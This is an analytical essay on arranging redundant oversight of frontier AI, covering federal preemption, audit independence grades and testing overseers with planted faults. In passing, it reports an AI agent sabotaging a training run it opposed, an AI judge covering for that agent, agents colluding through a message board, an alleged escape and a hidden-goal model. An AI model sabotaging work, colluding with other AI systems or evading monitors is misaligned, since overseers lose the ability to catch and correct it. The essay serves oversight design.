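As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The restriction has no end date, whereas the one in the June draft would have expired after three years.

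States would keep their general laws, so California could presumably still bring a public nuisance suit like the one against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations of the reporting and verification rules. States would lose the power to write their own frontier rules but gain better information than California got from its subpoenas. However, a federal suit over the same violation would put a state's suit on hold or prevent the state from starting one. If a court dismissed the federal case without deciding the merits, the state could resume. If the federal government settled for little, the state might have no case left.

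In November Trahan proposed replacing this clause with a floor, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. She has not released the full text. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis argued for a similar national minimum, which states could exceed, in December 2025. A floor would preserve independent detection better than the original clause, because a state could require a second verifier or run its own tests.

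A federal law that overrides only less protective state laws would still leave disputes about which state rules survive. If a state requires faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits, someone must decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Companies could also still have to file nearly identical reports in several places. Congress could avoid much of that burden by letting states accept the federal report form while keeping their power to investigate.

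### Rival designs

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government both examine developers itself and supervise private verifiers. Developers would choose some of their verifiers, but in the plan's final phase the government would assign one to each area of risk. Assigning verifiers deals directly with the problem of developers picking lenient ones. Under the plan, a public and a private examiner could also look at the same danger. But this requires a capable government examiner, and the United States has only a small one.

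Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for mandatory government review. This would make a voluntary check dependable, and it would not have to replace any private tester. Its value would depend on whether the reviewers ran their own tests or just read the developer's results, and on whether they could delay a release.

Another proposal is an industry body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that examines American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine or expel its members, so a similar body for AI could act on what it found. But its members would pay for it, as Washington Mutual's fees helped pay for the Office of Thrift Supervision. It would be most useful under a government agency that also examined some companies directly.

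Other reformers want a new expert agency, which could concentrate scarce skills and protect them from a department with other priorities. But if it absorbed every existing tester, a single weak director could undo both benefits.

| Proposal | Reviewers it adds | Reviewers it removes | Who could act on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Mandatory federal evaluation, yearly auditors, certified assessors | States, on frontier safety | Mainly the developer |
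| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Yearly auditors and licensed verifiers | States as authors of frontier rules | The Commerce Secretary; courts |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | The same, plus any that states require | Only weaker state requirements | The same, plus states with stricter laws |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Government examiners and assigned verifiers | None necessarily; developers lose some choice of verifier | The government can order a further examination |
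| Mandatory government review | A government reviewer | None necessarily | Depends on whether the review can delay a release |
| Body modeled on FINRA | An examiner funded by the industry | None, if government examiners remain | The body itself, through fines or expulsion |
| New expert agency | A specialist regulator | Any testers it absorbs | The agency, if Congress gives it the power |

Of these options, the FRONTIER Act with a floor comes closest to preserving both independent detection and multiple bodies that can act. It would be better if the government assigned the verifiers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. OpenAI's blueprint is strong on testing but doesn't change who makes the final decision. Keeping only the present state laws would preserve several bodies that can sue, but few that examine models themselves.

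### Do the AI safety institutes duplicate each other?

The same argument arose internationally after several governments set up AI safety institutes. Critics complained in 2024 that the institutes duplicated the work of existing agencies, and defenders replied that redundancy gave additional lines of defense.

Keeping separate AI institutes is useful when each does its own testing, as the American and British institutes did when they found different weaknesses in OpenAI's products in 2025. A merged institute might have found the same weaknesses, but it would have depended on a single budget that could be cut and a single set of political leaders who could redirect its work. Neither institute could order OpenAI to fix the weaknesses, so having both did not strengthen enforcement.

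The institutes also belong to an international network, called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. It works mainly on how to test models and compare results, and its members have run joint tests. It is not a regulator. OpenAI hopes the network will eventually help governments check whether others are keeping agreed safeguards in place.

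Common methods make it easier to tell whether two institutes disagree about a model or just ran different tests. But they can also give every member the same blind spot, as ExploitGym's flawed tasks did for those who relied on the benchmark. The network could limit this risk by agreeing on a core of shared tests and leaving each institute time and money for tests that the others don't run.

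## How can overseers be arranged so that their redundancy works?

Extra overseers add little if they all miss the same dangers, if each leaves the work to another, or if they notice a danger and nobody acts. These failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, reviewers who talk often are less likely to leave gaps between their tasks but more likely to adopt each other's mistakes.

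### Making overseers miss different things

A reviewer who repeats another's test will mostly miss the same problems. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that a useful reviewer needs a different task or separate information, and sometimes a separately built tool. For the chemistry model, one tester could question it as a novice would while another examined the model's internals for knowledge of poisons. But results from different methods are hard to compare. If only one tester finds a danger, someone has to decide whether the model is dangerous or the method is faulty.

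To have separate evidence, reviewers need to gather records themselves instead of reading the developer's selection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that auditors sample a company's logs at random and run their tests where the company can't watch. They also want auditors to compare the computing power a company has used with the models it has disclosed, which could reveal a large training run the company didn't mention. This is technically hard, and an auditor who works for several developers might leak one company's secrets to another.

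Using different AI tools is a cheaper way to make overseers differ. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge read the record of the agent's actions and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A model from another company might have reported it, but Kohli's results from a panel of judges suggest that changing companies removes only a small part of the errors that models share. A person, or a simple program that checks whether an agent contacted an outside address, has less in common with the agent, though the program will find only what its writer thought to look for.

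An auditor may also go easy on a developer that chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying the same fee whatever the result does not solve this, because the auditor may still expect a lenient report to bring more work. A common rule in other fields is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. AI auditors may be unable to follow this rule because there are so few frontier developers. A government could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

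If one government office assigned all the auditors, it could weaken every audit at once by choosing badly. It would also have few people to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many experts own shares in the AI companies or have recently worked for them. The proposed compromise would bar experts from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own, but let them help if they disclose those shares.

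### Grading an audit's independence

People usually describe an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander would replace this with three grades from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor share with the AI system it audits? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The system itself, because the evidence is its own account |
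| 1 | A second team under the same managers | Some tools or hosting, but a different version of the model | The company that runs the system or stores its logs |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody without leaving a trace, once an outside witness has logged the records |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI model, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Nobody without leaving a trace, even before logging, unless they break into the secure hardware |

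The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor uses the same AI model as the system under audit, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If either side won't disclose which model and tools it uses, the middle grade can't be higher than 1. A named person must sign the final opinion, even if AI systems did most of the checking.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how various audits would perform on an imaginary AI agent that checks a company's invoices. They considered four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice, an employee who rewrites the log, and secret cooperation between the agent and an AI auditor. In their version of a conventional internal audit, a second agent built on the same model rechecks the work from ordinary logs, and a human team reports what it finds. This audit would surface 5.9% of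 the first two kinds of fault, the only ones it could in principle detect. It would find none of the other two, because ordinary logs hold no reliable trace of them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each AI system misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause the two systems share. The second system would then catch only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assume that the human team reports 60% of those catches, which gives the 5.9% figure. They did not measure any of these inputs, and the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other values they consider plausible. The calculation also leaves out any faults the human team might find itself. The figure illustrates how two weaknesses multiply, but it doesn't measure how well real internal audits work.

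The same calculations suggest that better tools can matter more than hiring an outside firm. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's AI model catches 8.9% of its worst kind of fault, even with records that nobody can secretly alter. An internal team with a different model and the most secure records catches 51.6%. But the calculations assume that pressure from an employer or client affects only whether an auditor reports a fault. An auditor who wants to please a client may also choose easier tests, so the comparison probably undervalues auditors the developer doesn't pay.

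### Should the lowest grade count?

The case for counting the lowest grade is that anyone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one safeguard. A corrupt auditor can ignore good evidence, and forged evidence can fool an honest auditor. Averaging would hide the failed safeguard, since grades of 3, 3 and 0 would still produce a respectable 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander found that, across all 64 combinations of grades, averaging gave an audit more credit than it deserved in 92.2% of them, compared with 26.6% for taking the lowest grade.

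The objection is that the three scales measure different things, so a 1 for control may be much less serious than a 1 for evidence. The internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because it works under the company's managers, yet it caught 51.6%, while an audit with a 2 on every scale catches only 45.8%. The internal team's lead depends on an assumption about how well the best tools work, and under a less generous assumption its catch rate falls to 30.6%.

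Ghanem and Al-Bander concede much of this and want auditors to publish all three grades, with the lowest as a summary. That seems right, because the lowest grade is useful for warning that something may be badly wrong with an audit but doesn't help much in choosing between two decent ones.

METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack shows the danger of relying on the overall grade. The investigation would probably get a 1, because the investigators used an OpenAI model for most of their analysis and got their records from OpenAI. Yet they corrected the first account of why the agents had attacked. A high grade doesn't guarantee that an audit is useful, because an auditor free of the developer's influence can still ask the wrong questions.

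Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale with four levels. The higher the level, the less auditors have to trust the company. The first level is the best practice of early 2026, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A single level is easier for the public to understand, but a developer can see what to fix from three separate grades.

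### Making sure someone does the work

Naming one body to act first makes it harder for each overseer to assume that another will act. In American infrastructure, for example, each sector has a lead federal agency that brings owners and operators together, according to Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Brundage and colleagues similarly want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, even when specialists do parts of it. They cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved the results.

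A named contact might also have helped Australia, where OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to a general mailbox.

Naming one body to respond first may make the other overseers relax even more, and a weak body may delay the rest, as Washington Mutual's main regulator did. A deadline would limit this problem. For example, if the named body had not responded within three days, the next one could act without its permission.

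A duty to answer every objection in writing makes it harder to ignore a warning. After OpenAI's alert of June 27, someone would have had to explain in writing why the agents' messages were harmless, and the leaders who dealt with the July 5 outage could have read that explanation. But nobody could write an answer to every automatic alert, so the duty should cover only objections that a reviewer has signed. Managers may also write cautious, empty answers if they expect them to be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

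Overseers could also record their judgments before they confer. This prevents a confident colleague from talking them out of a correct objection before they have made it. It also shows who has done the work, because a reviewer who relied on someone else will have little to record. DeBardeleben describes software at Los Alamos National Laboratory that applies this rule to AI agents. Several agents do the same task separately, then review each other's answers and revise their own. The software keeps both the first and final answers, so a person can later see whether the discussion corrected a mistake or introduced one.

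Requiring reviewers to record their judgments before conferring causes delay, and two reviewers may each spend a day on something they could have settled by asking a colleague one question. An overseer who sees immediate danger should therefore be free to warn the others at once.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

If overseers agree on a decision rule before they see the results, managers can't demand more proof when an objection is inconvenient. A rule can also save time. In the escape that California alleges happened on September 20, for example, OpenAI could have authorized its monitor to pause the training run immediately and left people to decide whether to restart it.

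A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong. One written for last year's models may stop a harmless test or fail to cover a new danger. Overseers should be able to revise the rule, but only between decisions, so that nobody can change it to get a particular model released.

Rules can also contain exceptions that weaken them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without those safeguards. A company may have good reasons not to be the only cautious one, but this exception lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest.

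### Agreeing on responses across organizations

Developers' safety policies mostly say what each company will do about its own models. Mengesha argues that they neglect what several organizations should do together when prevention fails, so people will have the most important conversations for the first time during a crisis. His solution is a public registry of response plans:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems.
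2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that says what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use.
3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and conflicts, and suggests improvements.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

Suppose that before July 2026 the registry had included an attack by AI agents of unknown origin. Hugging Face might have planned to notify every frontier developer, and each developer might have planned to search its own records within a day. Agreeing on these plans could have helped OpenAI trace the attack to its own agents sooner, though it would not have prevented the break-in.

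Mengesha supports the idea with experiments based on climate change, in which a group loses everything unless its members contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When players don't know how large a contribution is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to hold back. Published plans could reduce that doubt by showing what the others intend, although a player in an experiment has much less to lose than an AI company.

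Companies have reasons to resist specific plans, which limit what managers can do later and weaken their position when they bargain with regulators. Writing plans and watching for the warning signs takes skilled staff, and the benefits go largely to other organizations. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans with advantages such as access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

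The bond makes a company's promise more believable, but it also gives the company a reason to deny that its plan has been triggered. Someone else would have to decide whether it has, preferably from evidence the company doesn't control. The registry would work best for foreseeable emergencies, and a panel might not have foreseen agents cooperating through an improvised message board.

### Sharing New York's safety reports

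New York will soon receive confidential safety reports from frontier developers. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing them with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He points out that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents in the July attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Outsiders can't test such a model without the company's help, so a confidential report may be the most another state can get.

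More readers might catch something that New York overlooked, but they would all be reading evidence that the developer wrote. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, developers must also describe their own risk assessments, security for unreleased models and use of outside assessors, so even the information about outside assessors comes from the developer.

The states may also share a gap in their reporting requirements. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that New York's law borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident. If that definition excludes an agent's escape when nobody is injured, sending the reports to California won't reveal the escape.

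Sharing the reports also creates more places for them to leak from, and a state that gets them free may see less need for testers of its own. If New York attaches its opinion, officials elsewhere may adopt it instead of forming their own. The states could avoid this by sharing the facts immediately but withholding their opinions until each state has recorded one. Urgent warnings would still have to go out at once.

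New York is also starting to collect separate evidence. In November 2026 it launched a state-run testing program at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The program can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it would not have had access to the unreleased model in the July attack. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that the university center will help the state review developers' safety frameworks. The center can therefore compare a company's claims about a public model with its own test results, which would be more useful to other states than another copy of the claims. A proposed second law would also require audits by state-licensed firms, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

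### Testing overseers with planted faults

Whether these arrangements work is a guess until someone measures how often overseers miss the same danger. A good way to measure this is to plant known faults, have overseers look for them separately, and count the ones they all miss. This works better than using real dangers, because nobody knows how many of those have escaped everyone.

Suppose a regulator plants 100 faults and two reviewers each miss 20:

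| | Second reviewer catches it | Second reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches it | 72 | 8 |
| First reviewer misses it | 8 | 12 |

If the two reviewers' errors were independent, the second would miss 20% of the 20 faults that the first missed, which is four. Instead, both missed 12. The second reviewer cut the number of undetected faults from 20 to 12 rather than to four, so the regulator gained half of what it expected. If the reviewers were independent and the faults equally hard to detect, both would miss 12 or more of the same faults in fewer than one in 100,000 tests.

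The correlation between the two reviewers' misses is 0.5, but this doesn't show why they miss the same faults. The regulator could investigate by repeating the test with new faults and changing one thing at a time. If the number of faults both reviewers missed fell from 12 to 5 when the second reviewer collected its own records, the likely cause would be shared evidence. If it fell only when the second reviewer switched to another AI model, the likely cause would be the shared model.

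A third reviewer would help show whether there are faults that no reviewer can catch. Under the common-cause formula, about 11 of the 100 faults would get past all three reviewers, if the reviewers are similar. If faults instead vary gradually in difficulty, about nine would. A difference of two could easily be chance, but with 500 faults the expected numbers are 56 and 44, which are much easier to tell apart.

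The test also needs cases with no fault, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report false alarms alongside the detection rate wherever both have been measured. They describe a company that did this for its own record-checking tool and reported no false alarms in 60 fault-free cases. However, the company ran the test itself, and the tool does not audit AI agents.

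Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, since the people who plant them can't include a danger that nobody has imagined. Records of past incidents could provide good, realistic faults. A regulator could mix the logs in which OpenAI's agents first used a message board with ordinary logs and see which overseers notice. To test for dangers such as poison recipes without creating a dangerous model, it could train a model to reveal a harmless code word instead. Overseers will also try harder if they know about the test, a problem Bunn saw with exercises for guards, so some faults should appear unannounced in their normal work.

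In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but unlike the others, it had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. This is encouraging evidence that deep access helps, but a test with a single planted fault can't show how often different teams miss the same faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a larger study, in which AI auditors with varying amounts in common with the audited agent would look for several kinds of planted fault. They say no one has yet measured what share of misses have a common cause in audits of AI agents. They also point to a gap in an older profession, financial auditing, where a review by Britain's audit regulator found that none of the six largest accounting firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.
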